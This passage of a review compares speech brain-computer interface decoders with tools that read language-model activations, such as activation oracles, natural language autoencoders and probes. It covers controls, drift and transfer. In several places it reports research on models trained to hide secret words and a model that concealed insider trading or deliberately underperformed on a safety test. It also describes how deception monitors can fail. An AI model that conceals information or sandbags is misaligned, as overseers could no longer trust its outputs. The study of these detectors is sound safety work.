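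Khajehnejad and colleagues nevertheless want the same transparency for all speech BCIs. They ask researchers to state which language model they used, what text it was trained on and whether they adapted it to the participant. They also ask for ablations, which are tests with one part of the system removed or replaced. For "bring me the blue cup", researchers could test the prior without the recording, the phonemes without the prior, and the complete system. Readers could then see which words came mainly from the brain.

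### When the user can correct the output

Someone who wants to order a drink may not care whether "cup" came from neural evidence or from a language model. If the screen shows what the user meant to say, the prior has saved effort without doing harm. Phone dictation also uses a language prior, and Card and colleagues compare their participant's results with its error rate of about 5%.

This argument depends on the user being able to reject a wrong sentence. Card's participant saw the decoded words as he tried to say them. He could use the eye tracker to mark a sentence as right or wrong, and he could spell a word the decoder had missed, such as an unusual name. When the team checked all 43 sentences from one conversation session with him, the word error rate was 2.5%. In the "cub" example, he could see that the decoder had printed "cup" and spell "cub" instead.

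But corrections take time and effort, and people who often use rare words or unusual names will need more of them. A tired user might accept a sentence that is only close to what they meant. Khajehnejad and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the effort of correction as well as accuracy. They also suggest that decoders display their confidence, or print nothing when the evidence is weak. An ordinary confidence score wouldn't be enough, since the decoder in the example assigned 87% confidence to a word that the recording counted against. A display could instead mark words where the neural evidence and the prior disagree.

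When a system speaks immediately, the user cannot check its words first and can correct misunderstandings only afterwards. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* lists an offline test of one such voice decoder, in which listeners misunderstood about 5% of its words. Listeners also apply their own language prior, so they may hear "cup" when the voice said something closer to "cub".

The argument also assumes that the person was trying to communicate, which is less certain for inner speech. It fails when nobody who knows the intended message checks the output. This is the case with an activation verbaliser, a decoder that describes a language model's activations in free text.

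## When a decoder of activations writes its own sentences

An activation verbaliser is a language model that describes the activations of another model, the target, and is usually a modified copy of it. It can describe a plan that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe can only choose among the labels its developers supplied.

This freedom also makes the output harder to check. Willett's team could set aside the language model in T12's decoder and examine the phonemes alone. A verbaliser has no such intermediate output, because a single network processes the activation and writes the sentence. If the sentence is "the model is about to delete the log files", that information may have been in the activation, or it may be what any good language model would predict from a few traces of the prompt.

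### Inserting an activation into a new prompt

The simplest method, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024 as Patchscopes, requires no training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. As with Pochinkov's Continuation decoder, the researcher saves a vector from the target and inserts it into a second copy of the model. Pochinkov's method leaves the copy's prompt blank, but Patchscopes uses a prompt that calls for specific information, such as "The name of the city is". If the vector comes from the end of a text about the Louvre, the copy might continue with "Paris".

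Researchers usually test Patchscopes by inserting the vector at each of the copy's layers and counting a success if any output contains the answer, so the method gets many guesses at each question. When Li and colleagues allowed only one guess, its accuracy at naming a country's currency fell from 31% to 11%.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

In LatentQA (2024), Pan and colleagues trained the verbaliser instead. They gave the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and had it hold conversations. The verbaliser received the model's activations and learned to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?". The researchers could check its answers because they knew the instructions.

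Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to about a million training examples and named the resulting models after the title. Their data consisted of:

- LatentQA's questions about instructions;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive, adapted from seven existing datasets;
- passages of text, where the oracle receives the activations for 1 to 20 tokens and has to output up to 20 tokens that come before or after them.

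The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by the question. At each placeholder, the researchers add the activation to the vector that is already there, after scaling it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $v$ is the activation from the target, $h$ is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, and $h'$ is the result.

About 600,000 of the examples are passages, according to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They come from existing collections of text, so the "next" tokens aren't necessarily what the target would have written. The oracle learns what tends to follow a given activation, which helps it predict text but isn't the same as learning what the model has prepared. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes training the oracle on the target's own output and on activations from several layers.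 In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the oracle receives activations from every layer, and in a quarter of the examples it has to predict a response or the next step in a chain of reasoning.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on twenty copies of Gemma 2 9B that had each learned to help a user guess a particular word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. On another task, where the model followed a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle. The team also warns that the oracle often guesses wrongly and isn't trained to express uncertainty.

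### Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

Training an oracle to answer questions requires questions with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for everything in an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by using the activation itself as the answer key. Their method pairs a verbaliser with a reconstructor, a second model that turns a description back into a vector. Each round of training works as follows:

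1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes descriptions of it.
2. The reconstructor converts each description into a vector, without access to the original activation.
3. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that led to close matches, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring its vectors closer to the originals.

The team reports the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

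$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. A system that always outputs the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This objective doesn't require readable English, so both models start by learning from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to that style. This first stage gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, using activations from a corpus that is about 95% ordinary text and 5% transcripts of earlier Claude models.

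The summaries may be a problem because the team asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" and which words it would expect next. The verbaliser therefore starts by imitating another model's guesses about the text, and it would describe the target as expecting certain words even where the target had prepared nothing.

A couplet illustrates the difficulty. At the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit", and it did. But the decoder could easily have guessed "rabbit" from the first line, which mentions a carrot and ends with a near-rhyme. The team edited the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed vectors from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the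 time. This shows that the reconstructed vectors can influence the rhyme, but adding a vector that represents "mouse" might favour that word whatever the model had planned.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction score shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description could still be wrong about what the activation represents.

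Fraser-Taliente's results support this concern. One description of a text on Korean history mentioned a chronicle that the text didn't. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction most, but deleting a false claim on a related subject did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one. A wrong detail can therefore help the reconstructor by pointing to the right subject, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately.

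A reconstructor may also be able to get much of its score from the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text, without any description. Its FVE was 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for a version of the method that described activations from 12 positions.

They also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vaguer. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary verbaliser wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained this way wrote "likely university setting". Adding the reward only for a short final phase of training made claims about the text more accurate with much less loss of detail.

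### What the verbaliser could have guessed

Anthropic's 2026 announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, compares activations to neural activity in the human brain. Tang's fMRI decoder is a close parallel to a verbaliser, but Tang's team knew which story each volunteer had heard. Researchers can usually check a verbaliser only against the target model's later output, and the verbaliser could predict that output accurately for several reasons.

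The activation might contain the target's own answer, or enough of the prompt for the verbaliser to work out an answer, which researchers call text inversion. The verbaliser could also rely on the wording of the question and what it learned in its own training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that its verbaliser starts from the same base model as the target, so the two share their priors, and that its experiments don't separate them.

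Li and colleagues tested whether verbalisers needed the activations. They used six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. As a text-only baseline, they gave a copy of the same model the original text and the question.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser trained with LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
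| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

The team then trained a separate model to recover the original text from activations. An ordinary copy of Llama that received only the recovered text named 82% of the currencies and 76% of the sports. The trained verbaliser, which received the activations, named 79% and 84%. Recovering the text could therefore account for most of the verbaliser's success on these questions, although this doesn't prove that the verbaliser works that way.

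A harder test used facts that appear in neither the prompt nor the verbaliser's training. Li's team invented people with attributes such as favourite foods and sports, and trained the target on their biographies. When the attributes fitted the people's names, the verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When the team shuffled the attributes so that the names no longer predicted them, accuracy fell to 3%. With entirely invented names and attributes, accuracy was zero on every question. The verbaliser's answers about the shuffled people matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, which suggests it was guessing from the names.

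In another experiment, the verbaliser had learned the invented facts but the target had never encountered them. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero, but the one trained with LatentQA answered between 12% and 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. Even so, the invented answers must have come from the verbaliser.

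The verbaliser may not be the only cause of the low scores. Linear probes trained on activations for the invented people were right only 18% to 38% of the time. The facts may have been hard to find at the positions the researchers examined, even though the target had learned them.

### Secrets that the text doesn't contain

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled attributes. Training on all three kinds of data raised the oracles' accuracy on open models from about 5% to 14%, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The activations came from a prompt that contained only the person's name, so some of the extra accuracy must reflect what the target model had learned. But the open models could answer open-ended questions about these people more than 80% of the time, so the oracles still missed most of what the models had learned.

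*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides clearer evidence that verbalisers can report information that isn't in the text. It examines twelve models, made by training four base models to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbaliser had never been trained on the altered models, but it named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. For each base model, the prompt and user's message were identical across the three versions, yet the verbaliser produced three different answers, which neither text inversion nor a fixed preference for one word can explain.

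Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but doesn't report when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog post's author, the period when an old book was written, or the native language of a language learner who had written an essay. With almost every wording of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it received descriptions of its activations than when it received the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, received only the text and was far more accurate than Qwen was with either.

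The text therefore contained the information, but Qwen couldn't easily report it. The comparison may still make the verbaliser look better than it is, because it had been trained to write descriptions, while the copy of Qwen that received the text had no extra training. A fairer baseline would be another copy trained to write the same kind of descriptions from the text.

Results are less encouraging for ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours and tested how changes to the prompt affected them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once after the researchers renamed two misleading parameters. Another model then tried to predict such effects, either from the transcript alone or with help from an oracle or a natural language autoencoder.

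Neither tool improved the predictions in tests with two target models and predictors from three companies. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that caused it, but stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. The secret-word models were specially trained on one narrow task, which may make their secrets unusually easy to find. The activations may also contain little information about what the model would do with a different prompt.

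### Changing or removing the activation

Each of the following controls shows whether a description depends on something in the activation, but they rule out different explanations.

| Control | If the description is just as accurate or doesn't change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model that has the text but no activation | The activation adds nothing that this model can't get from the text | A stronger model may get more from the text |
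| The verbaliser with no activation | The question and the verbaliser's own knowledge are enough | The verbaliser may behave oddly without its usual input |
| Random numbers in place of the activation | The same conclusion | Random numbers are unlike any real activation |
| An activation from another prompt | The description doesn't depend on this prompt | Changing the prompt changes the subject as well as any plan |
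| An activation from a run with the same nearby text but a different internal answer | The description follows the likely answer and not the model's | Such runs are difficult to construct |

Random numbers are as weak a control here as in the EEG studies. An activation from another prompt is better, but a verbaliser that recovers only the topic of the text will still pass that test. The last control, where the model's answer differs from the one a reader would expect, is the most demanding.

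The text determines an unaltered model's activations, so researchers can't get two different internal answers from the same model and the same complete text. To get two, they can train the model to have a secret, steer it, or change an earlier part of the prompt and show the verbaliser only the activations from later, unchanged words.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an experiment of this last kind with the oracle for Qwen3 32B. The maths problems came in two versions, one complete and one missing necessary information. The researchers selected 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in the model's reasoning about either version. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing.

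This is strong evidence that the oracle's answers didn't track whether a problem was complete, but weaker evidence that oracles ignore activations in general, because the neutral fragments may not have carried the relevant information. The researchers could have tested for that information by training a probe on the same activations. In a separate test of whether a user's preference had influenced an answer, such a probe had an AUC of 0.77 and the oracle 0.60, although the researchers scored the probe on its training data.

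The researchers also removed the activations entirely. When they asked about topics that Qwen's training leads it to avoid, such as the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989, the oracle sometimes revealed more without the activations than with them. The oracle had learned these facts when it was still an ordinary copy of Qwen. On arithmetic problems, it kept answering "10" and "12", even when the correct answer was 138 or −8369.

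The oracle did better when the researchers steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate. It detected the shift even though the text hardly changed and a language model given the text flagged nothing unusual.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another way to filter out errors, which is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree. This should remove random errors, but a verbaliser that relies on its prior will make the same plausible guess every time.

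### A list of plans or a free description

Researchers can ask the verbaliser to choose the model's plan from a closed list instead of describing it freely. A short list helps, as a 50-word vocabulary helps a speech BCI, because there are fewer options to tell apart. The chance level is also known, and nobody has to judge whether a vague sentence counts as correct.

The oracle for Qwen3 32B gave vague or generic responses 49% of the time when it answered 77 questions about the model's reasoning freely. But when it had to choose one of four reasons why the model was changing its approach, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that received only the words at that point. There were only 15 of these multiple-choice questions, so the oracle's lead was about three correct answers.

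A list of possible answers can also introduce errors. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model's internal state indicates "evaluation" or "deployment", and can force it to answer with one of those words. The oracle might favour whichever option comes last, so the researchers ask the question in both orders and average the results. Averaging doesn't help if neither option is right. An oracle forced to choose between deleting a file and copying it will always pick one of the two, even if the model is about to email the file.

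The verbaliser can also use the options to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by about ten percentage points in either direction. They consider an unprompted description stronger evidence because no question has suggested the answer.

Free description can also lead to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply, and in one case before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The researchers doubt that they would have thought to ask an oracle the right question.

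Researchers could combine the two formats by using free descriptions to find possible plans, then testing those plans on new runs with a closed list. The options should be about equally likely given the text, as in Krasa's balanced word sequences, and should include "none of these".

### The same sentence from the wrong activation

In this invented example, a model has received the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and a verbaliser describes the activation at the line break as "A rhyming couplet; the next line will end with 'night'". The model then writes a line that ends with "night", so the verbaliser appears to have found the plan.

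The researchers run the model again with the same first line, but start the prompt with an instruction to end the couplet with "kite", and the model does so. They also try a couplet whose first line ends with "pain". For each run, they insert the activation from the line break and collect 20 descriptions.

| Activation from | Word the model writes | Descriptions that predict "night" |
|---|---|---|
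| "Fright" couplet, no instruction | "night" | 18 of 20 |
| "Fright" couplet, instruction to use "kite" | "kite" | 17 of 20 |
| "Pain" couplet | "rain" | 0 of 20 |

Comparing only the first and last rows would suggest that the verbaliser can read the planned rhyme. The middle row shows that it is probably recovering "fright" and guessing a common rhyme. A prediction of "night" is only slightly more likely when the model will write "night" than when it will write "kite":

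$$\frac{18/20}{17/20} \approx 1.06$$

If the researchers thought "night" was four times as likely as "kite" before they saw the description, they should think it about 4.2 times as likely afterward. The description of the first run therefore provided almost no evidence, even though it was true.

The result doesn't show that the model had no plan. The activations in the two "fright" runs might differ in a way that a probe could detect, even though this verbaliser's output hardly changed. A prediction of "kite" in the second run wouldn't have been conclusive either, because the verbaliser might have recovered the word from the instruction. The researchers could rule that out by training the model to prefer "kite" and leaving the word out of the prompt, as in the tests with "moon", "ship" and "snow".

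## Whether a decoder works on another day, person, prompt or model

Researchers usually train a decoder in one setting and want to use it in another. A speech BCI has to keep working on later days, and ideally for other people with implants. A plan monitor has to work on prompts its developers never tried and on later versions of the model.

Reports of successful decoder transfer are based on quite different tests. Suppose a decoder has learned to recognise "cup" from several people's brain activity, and researchers want to know whether it works for another person, T12.

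- In the hardest test, the decoder has never received a recording from T12 and has to recognise the word the first time she attempts it.
- In an easier test, T12 first supplies some sentences for calibration, and the decoder adjusts to her.
- In the easiest test, her recordings were part of the shared training data all along, and only the test sentences are new.

The last test can show that other people's data make T12's decoder more accurate, but not that the decoder would work for a new person. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* recommends also asking whether a result covers every participant or only those for whom decoding worked, and whether it adds new participants or reuses old recordings. Much of the work on implants in motor cortex reuses the public recordings of T12 and Card's participant, so many papers can depend on data from the same two people.

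### How the recordings change

The same attempted word doesn't produce exactly the same recording every day. The causes Khajehnejad and colleagues list include changes in the electrodes, fatigue, medication, motivation and the way the person tries to speak. Researchers call gradual change in the recordings "drift".

Willett and colleagues measured the effect of this drift by decoding the data from T12's test days again, using networks trained only on data from earlier days. The word error rate averaged 30%, compared with 23.8% in the original tests, when the network had also trained on sentences she attempted that day. The decoder was therefore still useful without same-day training. The team also compared the neural patterns for a fixed set of words on each pair of days, and found that nearby days had similar patterns. Such gradual drift is easier to correct than a sudden change.

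T12's recordings also changed within a day, so a decoder calibrated in the morning can be slightly out of date by the afternoon. This change helps explain why the word error rate was as low as 11.8% in the offline test that combined the better language model with training sentences recorded closer in time to the test sentences.

For Card's participant, there are recordings from a much longer period. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, calculated how much the signal at each electrode changed between resting and speaking. For each array, this gave a list of 64 numbers per day. They compared the lists from different days by cosine similarity:

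$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the lists from two days. The result is 1 if the lists have the same pattern across electrodes and 0 if they are unrelated. On three of the four arrays, the average similarity stayed above 0.6 even for days more than 18 months apart. The exception was the array in the upper part of area 6v, which responded little to speech.

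This is good evidence that the implant kept recording speech-related activity from the same places. It is weaker evidence about individual words, because it comes from comparing speaking with resting. The patterns for "cup" and "cub" could change considerably while the overall difference between speech and rest stayed the same.

### A separate input layer for each day

Both participants' decoders correct for drift with day-specific input layers. Most of the network is the same for every day, but the first step is different. In its simplest form, this step is

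$$x'_t = A_d \, x_t + b_d$$

where $x_t$ is the list of measurements at time $t$, $A_d$ is a matrix for day $d$, and $b_d$ is a list of offsets for that day. The rest of the network receives only the corrected measurements, $x'_t$.

Suppose one electrode records ten fewer nerve impulses per second on Tuesday than on Monday, whatever T12 is trying to say. An offset of ten in $b_d$ corrects this. If an electrode has shifted and now picks up some of the activity that its neighbour used to record, an offset isn't enough, but the matrix $A_d$ can handle the change because it can mix measurements from different electrodes.

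Training adjusts the shared part of the network using sentences from every day, and each day's layer using only that day's sentences. The shared part can therefore use months of data to learn what distinguishes P from B, and each day's layer only has to learn how that day's recordings differ.

Card's system has 512 measurements per time bin, so a full matrix has 262,144 entries and a list of offsets has 512. His team's earlier recurrent network used a day-specific linear layer. When they replaced that network with a transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, they found that adding a single day-specific vector worked better.

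A new day has no layer of its own until the user has supplied some data. In the 2026 system, this happens in the background while the participant talks:

1. After five or six new sentences, the software creates a vector for the day.
2. It assigns each new sentence at random either to training (67% of the time) or to validation, which means checking the decoder on sentences it hasn't learned from.
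3. It updates the network on small batches that combine sentences from the current day with sentences from three earlier days.
4. It keeps an updated version only if accuracy on the validation sentences has improved.

Including data from earlier days presumably stops the network from fitting a few recent sentences and losing what it had already learned. The validation step protects the user from an update that makes the decoder worse.

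### From daily calibration to everyday use

On T12's test days, collecting data and training the network took an average of 140 minutes. Card's participant had to wait much less. In 2024, Card and colleagues found a word error rate of 4.9% over the first 50 sentences of seven sessions. Their offline analysis suggested that the decoder could stay accurate for at least 20 days without new training data, and for months if the software kept fine-tuning it. By 2026, the participant chose to read between zero and 20 calibration sentences at the start of a day.

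Working for twenty days without new data shows that the decoder itself transfers across time, while staying accurate for months with continuous fine-tuning shows that the whole system, including its user, can keep up with drift.

The system also had to transfer from prompted sentences to everyday conversation. The 99% accuracy that Constantin reports comes from tests in which the participant repeated sentences from a screen. At home, he rated 183,060 sentences of his own:

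| His rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct immediately | 53.3% |
| Wrong at first, then corrected by him | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect (the remainder) | 7.7% |

The gap is smaller than it looks, because the participant marked a sentence as correct only if every word was right, and he often ran several sentences together. If errors were independent, 99% accuracy per word would make a 20-word sentence entirely correct about 82% of the time, and a 60-word one about 55% of the time. Card and colleagues still acknowledge that decoding was less consistently accurate in free conversation than with prompts.

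He also switched from vocalising to mouthing words silently, which he found less tiring. On prompted sentences, accuracy was above 99% when he vocalised, at 31 words a minute, and 96.5% when he mouthed, at 50 words a minute. The decoder had fewer measurements per word at the higher speed, so the drop in accuracy isn't due only to the switch to mouthing.

Other decoders need less recalibration or adapt more easily. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* reports a median accuracy of 90.59% over three months without recalibration in a man with ALS whose implant lies on the surface of the brain. But the system only had to choose among six spoken commands. Pandarinath (2026), in *FETTUCCINE*, presents a decoder that runs on a mobile device and has a word error rate as low as 4.39%. Fine-tuning kept its error rate on later days below 10%, the study's threshold for usable performance.

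### Learning from the decoder's own output

Training the decoder on whatever the user happens to say would remove the burden of calibration, but there is no record of what the user meant. Some systems therefore train on their own most confident output as if it were the correct answer. Researchers call this output a pseudo-label.

Test-time adaptation means updating a decoder while it is in use. One version from July 2025 makes several copies of the recording of one sentence, hides different stretches of time in each, and uses the copies for one small update to the network. It reduced the loss of accuracy on days not included in the training data and was fast enough for real-time use.

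The language prior can introduce errors here. Suppose T12 attempts "cub" and the decoder confidently prints "cup", as in the earlier example with the toy bear. If the software trains on "cup", the network learns to output P when she attempts B. The next "cub" is then even more likely to come out as "cup", because both the neural evidence and the prior now favor it. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that language priors can cause errors to cascade in this way, and recommend cautious updates that account for the decoder's uncertainty.

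Card's team largely avoided this when they fully retrained the decoder before sessions, using only prompted sentences and those the participant had confirmed as correct. But sentences that the decoder gets wrong are then less likely to enter the training data, so it may get the least training on the words it decodes worst.

The user adapts as well. T12 and Card's participant could see the decoded words while they were speaking, so they could learn which ways of attempting a sound worked best. Khajehnejad and colleagues point out that this makes improvements hard to attribute, because the decoder may have learned to read the person better or the person may have become easier to read. If both change quickly, each can end up adapting to behavior that the other has already changed.

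### Training one decoder on several people

Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* describes the need to collect data patient by patient as a major barrier to making speech BCIs widely available. Using other people's data would help, but their recordings don't have the same format. T12's implant produces 256 measurements per time bin, while the implant in Card's participant produces 512. Even if the numbers matched, an electrode in one person would have no counterpart in the other, because surgeons can't place arrays next to the same nerve cells in two brains.

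The usual solution extends day-specific layers to people. Each person gets an input layer that converts their recordings into a common format, and everyone shares the rest of the network.

BIT, which Zhang and colleagues trained on recordings from people and monkeys, works this way. About 98 of its 367 hours of pretraining data came from people and 269 from monkeys. The monkeys were performing movement tasks such as reaching, so their recordings could teach the network how electrode signals behave but nothing about words. After further training on T12's sentences, a single BIT decoder had a word error rate of 6.35% on her benchmark. The corresponding rate on the benchmark from Card's participant was 4.06%. Combining several decoders lowered the rates to 5.10% on T12's benchmark and 1.76% on the other.

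The best earlier result for a single decoder on T12's benchmark was 7.98%, so BIT made about a fifth fewer errors. The improvement doesn't come only from other people's and animals' data, because the pretraining data also included recordings from T12 and Card's participant. Zhang's team then fine-tuned and tested BIT separately on each of them, so this is joint training tested on people whose recordings were already in the pretraining data.

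Pretraining helped more with imagined speech, which had only 500 sentences from T12 and 712 from Card's participant. With a 50-word vocabulary, BIT's word error rate was 39% to 45% lower, in relative terms, than that of the same kind of network without pretraining. BIT also did better than a network first trained on the same person's attempted speech, labelled with the correct sentences. Broad pretraining without labels apparently helped more than labelled data from a related task, although BIT's pretraining also included the person's own recordings.

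Zhang's team found that pretraining on human recordings helped more than pretraining on monkey recordings. That makes sense if some of what transfers concerns speech or fine movement. If pretraining only taught the network to cope with noisy electrodes, recordings of monkeys reaching should have helped nearly as much as recordings of people talking.

*Cross-subject decoding of human neural data for speech Brain Computer Interfaces* describes a phoneme decoder trained jointly on data from T12 and Card's participant. The decoder applies a separate linear transform for each day and each dataset, like the $A_d$ and $b_d$ above, and matches or outperforms decoders trained on one participant. It could also adapt to new recordings of inner speech when the researchers trained only these transforms. Those recordings come from a collection that includes T12 and Card's participant, so this may partly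 be a test of a new task rather than new people. As recently as March 2026, Boccato, Olak and Ferrante wrote in *BrainWhisperer* that the ability of such decoders to generalise across participants was unexplored.

### Decoding someone new

The strongest evidence for transfer to new users of implants in motor cortex comes from *A generalizable speech neuroprosthesis* by Fogg, Card and colleagues (2026), which Khajehnejad and colleagues summarise. Six people with ALS or stroke took part, with between one and six electrode arrays each. The study contains two separate results:

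- Joint training on all six reduced the word error rate by an average of 51.1% compared with decoders trained on one person. At that average, someone with an error rate of 10% would go down to 4.9%.
- A decoder that had learned from other users reached an error rate below 7% for a person whose data the researchers had held out, after fewer than 200 sentences from that person.

Only the second result concerns a new user. Card's participant had supplied 473 sentences when his decoder first reached a word error rate of 9.8% with a large vocabulary. The new user got a lower rate with less than half as many sentences. Results can differ between two people for many reasons, including the position of their electrodes, so this shows that quick calibration is possible but not how many future users can expect it.

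A decoder can also avoid calibration altogether if it has another way to match electrodes between people. *Transformer-based neural speech decoding from surface and depth electrode signals* describes one that uses each electrode's anatomical position as well as its signal. The researchers tested it on 43 people whose data it hadn't been trained on. The correlation between the decoded and actual speech signals averaged 0.765, well above chance but lower than for decoders trained on the same person. However, this correlation doesn't show how many words a listener would understand. The participants could also speak, so the researchers had exact recordings to train on, which people who need a speech BCI can't supply.

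Using recordings from thin probes deep in the brain, Singh and colleagues found that a decoder derived from a group significantly outperformed decoders trained on individual data alone. The benefit should be largest when a person's electrodes miss important areas, because the decoder can learn from people whose electrodes cover those areas what usually accompanies the missing signals. Spalding, Duraivel and colleagues (2026), in *Shared latent representations of speech production for cross-patient speech decoding*, also propose combining data from several patients, using patterns of activity that their brains share. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that transfer between participants reduced the word error rate of an earlier decoder, from Makin and colleagues (2020), by up to 36%, but only in selected pairs.

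Decoders that read meaning face the same problem, since no two brains have the same folds or respond in exactly the same places. Tang and Huth (2025), in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, trained their fMRI decoder on people who had listened to many hours of stories. A new person then listened to some of the same stories or watched the same films, and the researchers used the paired scans to learn how one person's brain responses correspond to another's. The decoded text was related in meaning to what the new person heard, even when the scans used for this alignment came only from films without any language.

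Decoders that read imagined speech from EEG have been harder to transfer. In an October 2026 study, decoders trained on some people didn't work on others. This doesn't contradict the results above, because implants record a much clearer signal. It is also weak evidence about whether people imagine speech in similar ways, since EEG may be too noisy to pick up what they have in common.

### The same model with a different prompt

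The activations of an unchanged language model don't drift, so a probe needs no equivalent of a day-specific layer. But people use models with many kinds of prompts, and a probe that works on one kind may fail on another.

This happens because a probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If every training couplet that ends in "night" has a first line that ends in "fright", a probe can succeed just by detecting "fright", like the verbaliser in the earlier example. It would then miss a couplet that begins "The house was still, without a light,".

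Testing on a second, similar dataset, as Dong's team did, can miss such shortcuts.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested a bigger change in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained probes on simple material, such as statements Llama 3.3 70B made after being told to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic situations in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The area under the curve was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

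The probe's transfer without new data is impressive. But it used activations from the deceptive response itself, so it detected deception in progress, not a plan to deceive later. Deceptive responses also differ from ordinary ones in wording, which could explain some of the probe's success.

A change in input length alone can make a probe fail. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing designs did not generalize well from short inputs to long ones. One likely reason is that a probe that checks every token has many more chances to raise a false alarm in a long text. If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a false alarm, a 100-token text causes at least one about 1% of the time and a 10,000-token text about 63% of the time.

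The closest BCI equivalent of a changed prompt is a new task on the same day, rather than a new day. For example, the person might go from prompted sentences to conversation, or from vocalising to mouthing. The implant and the brain are the same, but the person is using them differently. Testing on new prompts is much faster, though. T12's public dataset contains 12,100 sentences from 25 sessions over four months, whereas researchers can run a model on that many new prompts in an afternoon. They therefore have much less justification for testing a probe only on prompts like those it was trained on.

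### Fine-tuned versions of the same model

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, for example to make it follow instructions or write code. This changes the model's parameters and therefore its activations, even for the same text. A probe trained on the original model computes a score $s = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is the direction the probe looks for and $b$ is a constant. If fine-tuning changes the activation by $\delta$, the score becomes

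$$s' = w \cdot (h + \delta) + b = s + w \cdot \delta$$

The effect depends on how much of the change lies along $w$. If $\delta$ is at right angles to $w$, the score stays the same, however large the change. If fine-tuning moves every activation by the same amount along $w$, all scores rise or fall together. In this invented example, the probe raises an alarm when the score is above zero:

| Model | Score before "night" | Score before other words | What the alarm does |
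|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +2 | −2 | Detects "night" only |
| Fine-tuned, all scores raised by 3 | +5 | +1 | Goes off every time |
| Fine-tuned, information moved to another direction | −1 | −1 | Never goes off |

In the second row, the probe still ranks the couplets perfectly, so its AUC is 1. Only the threshold is wrong. Researchers who report only the AUC would miss this failure, but a few examples from the new model are enough to correct the threshold. In the third row, changing the threshold doesn't help, and the probe has to be retrained.

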